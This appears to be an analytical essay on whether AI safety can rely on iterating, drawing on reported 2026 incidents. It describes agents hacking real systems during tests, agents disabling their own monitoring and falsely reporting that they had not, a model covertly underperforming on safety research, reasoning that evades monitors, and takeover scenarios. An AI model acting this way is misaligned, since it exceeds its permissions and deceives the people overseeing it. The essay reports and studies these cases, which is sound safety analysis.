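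Unlike the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn, which behaves well until it is strong enough not to, these agents misbehaved for weeks in ways that people could observe, and they often described what they were doing in their written reasoning. Small steps gave OpenAI the kind of early warning that the iteration premise relies on, but OpenAI failed to use it.

OpenAI also had safeguards that would probably have helped. Running the models with the software and instructions from its public ChatGPT product could reduce their propensity to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than a hundredfold. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim rests on a backtest that favors the monitor, because OpenAI had already improved it using lessons from the incident. METR and Redwood had no mandate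 to assess the safeguards or the planned fixes.

The damage was only partly reversible, because nobody can make information secret again once others may have seen it. OpenAI stopped the tests and quarantined the model, and it says the incident did not affect its customers' data. But the agents had obtained some of Hugging Face's private data and copied private test material into a public dataset.

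The new controls did not end the problem. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a September incident in which a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. OpenAI said it contained the incident. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two more cases, in early October, in which agents doing routine work treated ordinary instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's internal monitoring. One then falsely told its user that it had left the monitoring in place. OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet.

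### Other agents that reached real systems

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made it public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending, and the government said that the agent had not accessed any personal information. OpenAI's internal team had learned about three weeks before the intrusion that agents could get unauthorised internet access, and a prompt response in May might have prevented the intrusion.

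There may also have been cruder attempts before then. The research group Transluce found signs that AI agents had tried, apparently without success, to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce thought the attempts resembled the activity of OpenAI's agents but could not confidently link them to the company. If they did come from OpenAI, the failure appeared in a crude and harmless form before it caused real damage, but Transluce did not report the attempts to the Canadian government until 28 September.

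Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, in cases dating back to April. The models were supposed to find secret information on a fictional network but attacked real ones instead. Anthropic found the three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. If each incident was a single run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September.

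Other companies had similar failures. Meta disclosed on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test by Irregular, an outside security firm. Irregular said the incident involved a problem with the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in tests by Irregular. If one company had found and published its case in the spring, the others might have avoided theirs. Companies therefore need to share lessons with each other as well as apply them to their own later models, especially when they use the same contractors.

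Another Anthropic case raises doubts about correcting an agent while it is working. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute in the summer of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving harmful code. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic found it very difficult to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and was dealing with real people. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues worried that agents would persist in this way after finding a source of reward. Anthropic says its newer models are less likely to take such destructive actions.

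The table summarises how the main cases bear on carry-over and recoverability.

| Case | Earlier sign in a weaker system or test | Time unnoticed | Could people undo it? | Did the fix hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking in general | Yes, in simple agents by 2016 | Varies | Usually, in simple systems | Individual patches did, but more complex forms appeared |
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Yes, in assistants studied in 2023 | Up to three days | Mostly, by restoring the old version | Partly, on OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5 |
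| GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, in internal tests | Found before release | No release to undo | Unclear; GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra |
| Hugging Face breach | Yes, in training from May | 68 days from first sign to alarm | Partly; private data got out | First fix failed the same day; later controls had further lapses |
| Medicare portal | Yes, similar internet access in May | At least six weeks | No known lasting harm | Too early to tell |
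| Anthropic's test incidents | None reported | About three months for the earliest | Unclear | Anthropic reports better behaviour in newer models |

In most of these cases, people could have learned from an earlier sign. Recovering from a failure looks feasible for public releases, because a company can withdraw a model or hold it back. It looks harder during training and testing, when agents may act on real systems before anyone has judged whether the model is safe to release. The usual advice to test before release does not prevent harm caused by the testing itself.

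### Models that recognise tests

Even a careful developer can learn from a test only if the model behaves there much as it would elsewhere. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that it is being tested, may behave differently. Amodei and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem. They suggested trip wires, which are deliberate weaknesses that would expose a badly behaved agent if it exploited them, but warned that a capable enough agent could recognise a trip wire and do less obvious harm instead.

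GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card. thezvi argues that a model with unchanged alignment scores may therefore be worse than its predecessor. A simple calculation supports the possibility. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate r, except in tests it recognises, where it behaves perfectly. If it recognises a share a of its tests, developers will measure a rate of

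r(1 − a).

If a model misbehaves in 2% of its tests, but never in those it recognises as tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is about 2.9% if it recognises 30% of them and 5% if it recognises 60%. Two models can therefore have the same score even though one misbehaves much more often in real use.

Models may also behave better in real use than in tests. Mint's *If AI is getting harder to control* reports that an unreleased Anthropic model stopped an attack when it recognised that the target was a real organisation. Anthropic considered this a good sign but wanted more testing. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) describes a 3 December post in which OpenAI reported that models that reasoned more about how they would be graded followed warnings more often in real work than in comparable tests. Developers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming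 that tests always make models look safer than they are. OpenAI now recommends making tests more realistic and combining them with observation of real use and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour.

### Reasoning that reveals less

Developers also use people or software to check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for misbehaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable, meaning that misbehaviour was harder to detect from it. OpenAI later reported in a system card that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading this monitoring in some tests. This is a serious problem for OpenAI because monitoring reasoning is one of its main responses to the Hugging Face breach.

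Monitors can miss a model's underperformance on safety research, as a case from November 2026 shows. OpenAI researchers, quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, noticed that Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety work, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, and it met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria when they described the work as improving capabilities, but about 10% when they described it as safety research. In most of the sessions where they had first noticed the problem, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the problem.

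The researchers found no evidence that Astra was deliberately sabotaging safety work. One of them, Marcus Williams, suggested that the model found the tasks questionable but did not want to refuse openly. Telling it to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits that explanation. The case is still evidence against assuming that safety findings carry over from one model to the next. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did not show this behaviour, so testing it more thoroughly would not have revealed the problem. The case is also a reason to be cautious about relying on automated researchers to fix alignment failures, since a model that does poor safety research could leave a problem unsolved without anyone realising why.

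Williams added that misalignment may get harder to detect as developers remove its visible forms. Shah and colleagues had suggested in 2025 that developers might want to avoid training a model on a monitor's verdicts, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

The effect could be large. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration of repeated testing, that a system has a 60% chance of being safe, a 30% chance of being unsafe in ways that tests reveal, and a 10% chance of being unsafe but able to pass every test. Further training raises the chance that the system is safe to 90% if it cures the failures that tests reveal, but leaves it at 60% if it only teaches the system to hide them. The system would pass every test in either case, so developers need some independent way to tell which has happened. Monitoring models' reasoning is less suited to this if that reasoning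 reveals less.

### Whether developers use the time

Gradual progress does not help if developers move on before fixing the failures they find. OpenAI slowed down after the Hugging Face breach. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026).

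OpenAI used the time to isolate its test environments better and to extend its monitoring, which it estimates uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. That is a considerable amount, and OpenAI says the changes also delayed its research. The breach shows why the changes were necessary, but OpenAI could have made many of them in May. It began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 46 days after the alarm.

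OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again after the September incident, which the Press Trust of India dated to 20 September. The company had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

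Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company also halted outside cybersecurity tests and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. But in February it had weakened its pledge to stop development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

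These decisions suggest that developers will stop for a while after a serious and embarrassing failure. There is much less evidence that they will stop because of early signs, or for as long as a fix takes. A typical leading model stays ahead for about seven weeks, so OpenAI did not risk much of its position by pausing for two. Anthropic's new policy would allow it to continue when a competitor is close behind, which is when it would lose the most by stopping.

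### The cases nobody reports

People can learn only from failures that someone noticed, survived and disclosed, and the public cases are a small part of the total. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. By late October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and METR had documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. These figures measure different things, and many of the incidents under investigation may turn out to be trivial.

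Companies have some control over which cases become public. In September, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy, along with six reports covering the previous six months. Google confirmed its three hacks only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), he claimed that the company had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times but had not answered detailed questions about those incidents. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and notified the organisations affected, and that every major AI company faced the same challenge.

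Clumsy failures are probably overrepresented among the known cases because they are easier to detect. For example, agents might conceal what they did in 20 out of 100 failures. If investigators found half of the other 80 but only 5% of the concealed ones, they would know of 41 cases, and only one would involve concealment. They might conclude that agents almost never conceal what they do, although agents did so in a fifth of the failures. METR and Redwood's finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is good evidence about the Hugging Face attack, but much weaker evidence about agents in general.

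The absence of any irreversible disaster is informative, because people would probably have noticed a large one, but the risk could still be substantial. If each of 100 independent incidents had a 3% chance of causing permanent harm, the chance that none of them did would be about 5%. A risk of that size would be intolerable if there were thousands of incidents. The calculation applies only to systems like those that caused the incidents, whereas Bostrom expected the decisive failure to come from a much more capable one.

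Selective news coverage can also make developers look worse than they are. Problems that engineers find in routine tests and quickly fix rarely make the news, so successful iteration is harder to see than a break-in. To judge how often iteration works, outsiders would need to know how many failures developers caught early and how many they missed. METR has called on AI companies to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations.

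## Whether the record carries over to AI that does AI research

The evidence so far comes from years in which people did most AI research and could still shut down or retrain the systems they built. Defenders of the no-iteration premise expect one or both of these conditions to end. If progress stays gradual until then, they would also expect the record so far to be smooth, so its smoothness gives little reason to reject their view.

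### Before and After

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a co-author of MIRI's 2014 agenda, divide AI development into two periods. In the first, an AI can neither kill everyone nor resist changes to its goals, while in the second it would succeed if it tried. Developers can safely test an AI only in the first period, but its alignment has to hold in the second.

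*A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement on the book's website, compares this to making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of a country. People could first make him mock dictator of a town. But Bob would know that the townspeople could still beat him up or take the job away, so his good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

Developers might try to fool an AI into believing it could take over, then train it not to. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only on an AI dumb enough to be fooled, and that hearing about a weapon is different from having built one. They also think a long record of success can mislead. Newtonian mechanics made excellent predictions in a huge range of cases but fails near the speed of light, and the only early hints of this were small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit.

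None of this depends on how fast AI improves, but the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks it should. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), he calls the book's view too binary. He argues that capabilities have grown continuously and that different skills pass human level at different times, so no single moment separates "Before" from "After". He expects AI to cause increasingly large accidents long before it could kill everyone. If developers still fail, he thinks it will be because they had many chances and failed at every one.

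A commenter on Barak's review replied that "Continuous motion between those points does not change the need to generalize across them." This seems right, because even if progress is smooth, at some point an AI that could not have overpowered people becomes one that could. But the reply doesn't show that alignment will fail at that point. As another commenter pointed out, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that developers must extrapolate from AIs that can't overpower people to AIs that can. Whether the extrapolation is likely to fail depends on how much an AI's behaviour changes once it has a real chance of overpowering people.

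A third commenter described the gap using two capability levels. The commenter supposed that AIs with bad intentions can reliably hide them above level X and can take over above a higher level Y. Researchers can catch and study such AIs only below X, but their methods have to work all the way up to Y. At the recent pace, AI would cross a gap of 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in about four months and a gap of 40 points in almost three years. Throughout that time, test results would look reassuring whether or not the AIs were safe. Slow progress would give people more time to develop other kinds of evidence, but also more time to become complacent.

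Barak doubts that X comes so early, because AIs would have to be perfect at hiding their intentions while still imperfect at everything else, and care enough about their successors' success to leave the takeover to them. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* adds that if progress is continuous, each AI is only slightly more capable than the AIs that monitor it. A reply to that post points out that if the usual training methods produce misaligned systems, the monitors will be misaligned too, and that a system that can't yet win has no reason to act.

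The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not wait, which is some evidence for Barak's view. The evidence would be stronger if investigators were as likely to find agents that wait as agents that don't.

### The sharp left turn

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would be much weaker if good behaviour tended to survive large gains in capability. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that at some point an AI will start to perform very well far outside its training conditions, and will master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training in them. He calls this the sharp left turn, and he expects alignment to break down as it happens.

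His reason is that many different tasks teach an AI the same general lessons about how to think accurately, because accurate thinking is useful in all of them, but no comparable pressure pushes its goals towards the ones its developers want. An AI can think accurately in pursuit of almost any goal. Once it reasons well enough, he argues, it will notice that letting people shut it down interferes with whatever it is trying to do, and it will stop accepting shutdown despite having been trained to.

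Soares's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, but it did so by giving them hunger and sexual desire, not an interest in descendants as such. When their human descendants became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented contraception rather than making reproduction their goal.

He also describes an imaginary company that trains its AI to obey instructions, accept shutdown in video games and answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI takes the left turn and stops behaving well. As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, the failure follows a good record, but Soares's AI need not have been pretending, since its earlier good behaviour was real but shallow.

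Soares says that by a "sharp left turn" he does not mean recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Self-improvement could cause such a turn, but humans overtook other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. Evidence that AI research done by AI feeds back only weakly into AI progress would therefore leave much of his argument intact.

Paul Christiano answered Yudkowsky's version of these arguments in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from experiments before it. He also rejects three steps in the reasoning:

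- Evolution is a poor comparison, because developers can shape training deliberately. Animal breeding is closer. If people had bred humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks today's humans would quite likely have both traits.
- Developers don't have to train a weak AI once and hope that its goals survive a huge increase in intelligence. They can keep training it as it gets more capable.
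- Researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it they may not notice other problems, but if they solve it they can then study the rest.

The second point matters most for step size. The company in Soares's scenario seems to stop correcting its AI before the turn. If the turn is spread over ten models, the company can retrain each one, so the good behaviour has to persist through only a tenth of the change at a time. But retraining fixes only the faults that developers can see, so this reply works only while AIs remain below level X.

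Christiano thinks the transition from AI with a large impact to an unrecognisably transformed world will probably take years, not decades, and possibly only months. He also expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their reply to the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Soares had anticipated the charge that his view can't be falsified. He named in advance some results that he would not count against it, such as a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers others. He said that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as might AI that passed certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he could not say which thresholds. He admitted that people who doubt him now may go on doubting until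 it is too late. His view could still be true, but its defenders can't claim much support from the record, because they have said that most of it is irrelevant.

### What a smooth record can distinguish

Part of the confusion comes from treating "takeoff will be sudden" as a single hypothesis. At least three deserve separate treatment.

The first is an early jump, in which a system that nobody finds very useful quickly becomes one far beyond human ability. The British mathematician I. J. Good suggested something like this in 1959. He thought that probably no machine would be really useful until it was close to a critical size, so the interval between having no very good machine and having many extremely good ones would be short.

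The second is smooth progress followed by rapid feedback, in which AI improves gradually while people do the research, then quickly once AI can do it. A comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* describes such progress as gradual and predictable until a jump to superintelligence. The commenter says it is difficult to stop at a system that can do research on its own but is not yet much more competent than humans.

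The third is smooth progress throughout, because research gets harder or some scarce input keeps the feedback weak.

The table shows how a smooth record should change someone's confidence in each. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Confidence before | Chance of a record this smooth | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early jump from a weak system | 33% | 10% | 6% |
| Smooth progress, then rapid feedback | 33% | 80% | 44% |
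| Smooth progress throughout | 33% | 90% | 50% |

The last column applies Bayes' rule, as with the Olympiad forecasts. The early jump loses most of its probability. This record was almost equally likely under the other two hypotheses, so their relative odds only move from 1:1 to about 1.1:1. The 80% is lower than the 90% because rapid feedback could have begun by 2026 but has not. Lowering the 80% to 70% would change the final figures only to 41% and 53%.

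An early jump is now less plausible, because hundreds of millions of people use AI systems that are far from superintelligent, which is hard to reconcile with Good's suggestion. But someone who rejected the no-iteration premise only because it seemed to require an early jump should now consider the second hypothesis.

In a discussion of *Sharp Left Turn discourse*, one participant was optimistic that capabilities would scale smoothly, except under recursive self-improvement. Another, who admitted to being uncharitable, left out the exception and summarised this as the claim that there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet. The optimist's actual position is reasonable, but it leaves open what happens under recursive self-improvement, which is the case that matters most.

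Even the third hypothesis does not establish the iteration premise, because slow, smooth progress could still end in an AI able to defeat correction.

### When research feeds on itself

Researchers need to know how strongly better AI speeds up AI research to separate the second and third hypotheses. Economic models show that a machine able to design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although Good claimed in 1965 that it unquestionably would.

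Shah and colleagues use a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

- A is the efficiency of AI software, so doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much.
- The left-hand side is the growth rate of A.
- I is the amount of research going into improving the software.
- λ measures how much faster progress gets when research effort increases. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the growth rate.
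- β measures how much harder further improvements become as A rises.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, c. Better software then lets the same chips do more research, so I = cA. Substituting this gives

(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β).

Each improvement now adds research capacity, which speeds up progress by an amount that depends on λ, and uses up an easier idea, which slows progress by an amount that depends on β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with A, so growth is faster than exponential. Economists write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls even though AI does all the research.

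The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates also depends on λ. The table compares how long the eleventh doubling of software efficiency takes with how long the first took.

| Returns to research, r | If λ = 0.4 | If λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.8 times as long | 4.1 times as long |
| 1 | The same | The same |
| 1.25 | 0.57 times as long | 0.25 times as long |

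With r = 1.25, each doubling time is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so the doubling times add up to a finite total, after which A is infinite in the equation. That total is about 18 times the length of the first doubling if λ is 0.4, and about 8 times if λ is 1. No real quantity becomes infinite, so some factor outside the equation must eventually limit growth. But if the first doubling took six months, the total would be about nine years with λ at 0.4 and about four years with λ at 1. An "explosion" in this sense could still leave time to iterate, at least at the start.

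### Estimates of r

Researchers can't yet measure r for fully automated AI research, so they look at other software. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil et al., 2024) had its best data on computer chess, where it estimated r for the program Stockfish at about 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The rough 95% interval is 0.54 to 1.12, so the data fit a slowing loop better than an accelerating one but don't rule out acceleration.

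The interval accounts only for statistical noise. Erdil and colleagues warn that they could not correct for reverse causation, for example if programmers put in more effort because the program was improving. They consider the chess result weak evidence that the measured effort caused the progress at all.

Shah and colleagues report median estimates above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software, but not significantly so. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarises the same research as finding returns of about 1.25 across several domains, and uses that value as its default. That summary is generous, because the domain with the best data had an estimate below 1.

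Another way to estimate r, if research effort and software efficiency both grow steadily, is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the available figures. Staff at leading AI companies has grown two- or threefold a year, and the stock of chips about 3.3-fold. Estimates of the yearly gain in AI software efficiency include 2.5-fold, threefold and tenfold. If research effort tripled every year, these would imply r = 0.83, 1 and 2.1. The lowest figure matches the chess estimate only by coincidence. The spread is more informative, because it runs from a loop that slows down (r = 0.83) to one that accelerates sharply (r = 2.1).

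### Experiments need chips

The equation models research as thinking alone, but AI researchers also spend much of their time running experiments. A million automated researchers would get little done if they were all waiting for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs and the other 90% into various experiments.

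A small change to the model shows the effect. Suppose research input is

I = (cA)^a · E^(1−a),

where E is a fixed amount of compute for experiments and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much thinking contributes. Growth now accelerates only if a × r is greater than 1. With r = 1.25, a has to be above 0.8. If thinking contributes 0.7, the product is 0.875 and the loop slows down.

This version is quite optimistic about growth, because it assumes that more thinking can always make up for fewer experiments. If it can't, the effect of adding researchers falls towards zero. But more efficient software can reduce the compute that experiments need, and companies keep buying chips. Shah and colleagues note that leaving experiments out makes the model too optimistic about growth, while holding compute fixed makes it too conservative. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite tried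 to measure how well thinking can replace experiments, but its results were inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues describe another way for acceleration to fade. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. The compute needed falls from 100 units to 50.5, so training becomes only about twice as efficient overall. AI is likely to help most where it can easily check its results, such as making existing code run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Progress might then come in spurts, each ending when the part that AI can't improve uses most of the compute.

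Acceleration could also be narrow, with AI becoming extremely good at optimising software without improving as quickly at tasks that are harder to check. A narrow system might be less able to take over, but it might also be better at improving AI than at working out whether the result is safe.

Revenue from better AI can strengthen the loop by paying for more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, include this effect along with feedback between research fields. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other research sectors makes growth infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Six years is very short for the world economy, but long compared with the time between leading models.

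### What companies have measured

Cunningham and colleagues extend the condition r > 1 to research that AI has only partly automated. They multiply r by how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable, and by how much more capable AI becomes when software improves. If the product exceeds 1, progress can speed up without any growth in staff or compute.

By their calibration, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Compounded over 14 points, about a year of progress at the recent pace, gains of 9% a point make research 3.3 times as productive, while gains of 15% make it 7.1 times as productive.

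They conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but think it is getting stronger. The 9% is based on speed-ups reported for AI engineers. These engineers may misjudge how much AI helps them, and coding is only one part of research. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a July note by two of them, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

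Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and the 26% refers to work under human supervision. It has also said it found no sustained doubling of its development speed.

These two findings are more compatible than they may seem. If AI did a share s of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

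| Share of the work AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |

At a 26% share, nobody should expect development speed to double, so the absence of a doubling is little evidence of what would happen at 90%. A steady rise in the share could produce a sharp rise in speed near the end. But these speed estimates are upper limits, and a shortage of chips could keep actual speeds far below them. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners rethink scenarios with long timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. They also want AI companies to track the extent of automation with standard measures, because outsiders would otherwise have to guess from indirect signs.

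OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, posted an OpenAI chart of the median researcher's daily AI spending at the company. It rose from close to $0 in February to about $600 by late August, mostly after July. Willison guesses that staff got access then to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. The chart is self-reported and measures only spending, so researchers could be using $600 of AI a day and making discoveries only slightly faster.

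Ramez Naam, a technology writer, makes this kind of criticism in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). On his reading, OpenAI's models have kept improving on benchmarks but have made no clear progress on the company's own real research tasks. If he is right, the share of work that AI does may be a poor guide to the share of discoveries it makes.

In September 2026, Exame reported on a paper with a more worrying conclusion, written by more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. According to the paper, some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that last months. The forecast is about the length of projects AI could automate, so it doesn't show how much faster the whole field would move.

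The most useful measurement would be progress per unit of compute and human labour as AI takes over more of the work. If AI led most research but progress hardly sped up, that would strongly support the third hypothesis. If each new model sped up work on the next by more than the previous model had, that would strongly support the second. Current figures are too early and depend too much on companies' own judgement to strongly support either hypothesis.

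### Smooth progress with no time to react

Rapid feedback would not violate Shah and colleagues' assumption of approximate continuity, which does not limit how fast AI progresses in calendar time. The assumption could therefore hold even if people had little time to fix safety failures.

A tenfold acceleration is a reasonable case to consider. Surveys since 2016 have asked AI researchers how likely it is that technological progress would become more than ten times as fast within five years of machines outperforming humans at every task. Most respondents have put the chance at about even or higher. At ten times the recent pace, the index would rise 14 points in five weeks, and the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra would take about four months.

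People would not automatically react faster if AI progress sped up. OpenAI took 68 days from the first sign of trouble to the alarm over Hugging Face. If progress were ten times faster than it has been recently, a delay that long would see almost two years' worth of progress at the recent pace.

Developers could still stop after each small step, but a pause of the same length puts them further behind as progress speeds up. When the field moves ten times as fast, a company that pauses for two weeks falls as far behind as it would in a five-month pause today.

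### Using AI to speed up safety work

Shah and colleagues answer that AI must accelerate safety research too. In the near term, they expect it to speed up capabilities and safety research at roughly similar rates, because both involve tasks such as writing code for experiments and building datasets. They find it hard to predict which will benefit more in the long run. They say that if AI helps capabilities research much more, developers may need to invest more in applying it to safety.

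Christiano similarly expects that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research. He doesn't think this solves the problem, but it does undermine the idea that self-improvement would make AI dangerous while safety research made no progress.

Safety work may fall behind even if AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, because some safety work depends on people. Suppose a company takes a large step in capability every six months and needs four months to find and fix a typical new failure. Three of those months are research that AI can speed up. In the fourth, people watch the system in real use and decide what to do, at their own pace. At first, the fix is ready two months before the next step. If AI makes all the research ten times as fast, the next step comes after 18 days, but the fix takes 39 days (9 of research and 30 of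 human work). The company therefore takes two more steps before the fix is ready.

The remedy in the same example need not be drastic. If the company waited 39 days between steps instead of 18, every fix would be ready in time and it would still advance more than four times as fast as before. But the company might not wait, especially if a competitor didn't.

Whether AI researchers can be trusted is a harder problem than how fast they make progress. Shah and colleagues expect automated researchers to make human ones obsolete before anyone builds superintelligence, if anyone ever does. Safety would then depend on bootstrapping, in which aligned AIs help align their successors. They acknowledge that only their first line of defence, training an aligned model, makes this possible. Monitoring and restricted access might stop a misaligned model from doing severe harm, but they can't make it try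 its best at safety research. Sabotage would also be hard to catch, because nobody knows in advance what the right answer to a new research question looks like.

Christiano is more hopeful about checking AI's work because he thinks verifying a result is much easier than producing one in almost every field. That is probably true of a faster piece of code, which people can run, but less clearly true of an argument that a new training method will keep a more capable AI honest, because the only conclusive test may come after the method has been used. If safety claims are harder to check than capability gains, AI will tend to speed up capabilities research more than safety research, even if nobody intends it.

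Developers therefore need the first AI that does most of their safety research to be reliably aligned with them, or at least honest enough for people to check its work. This is a version of the first-try requirement, but it looks easier to meet because it applies to a system much weaker than a superintelligence, which people could still test, retrain and replace. The early evidence is not entirely encouraging, since GPT-6 Astra did weaker work on tasks described as safety research.
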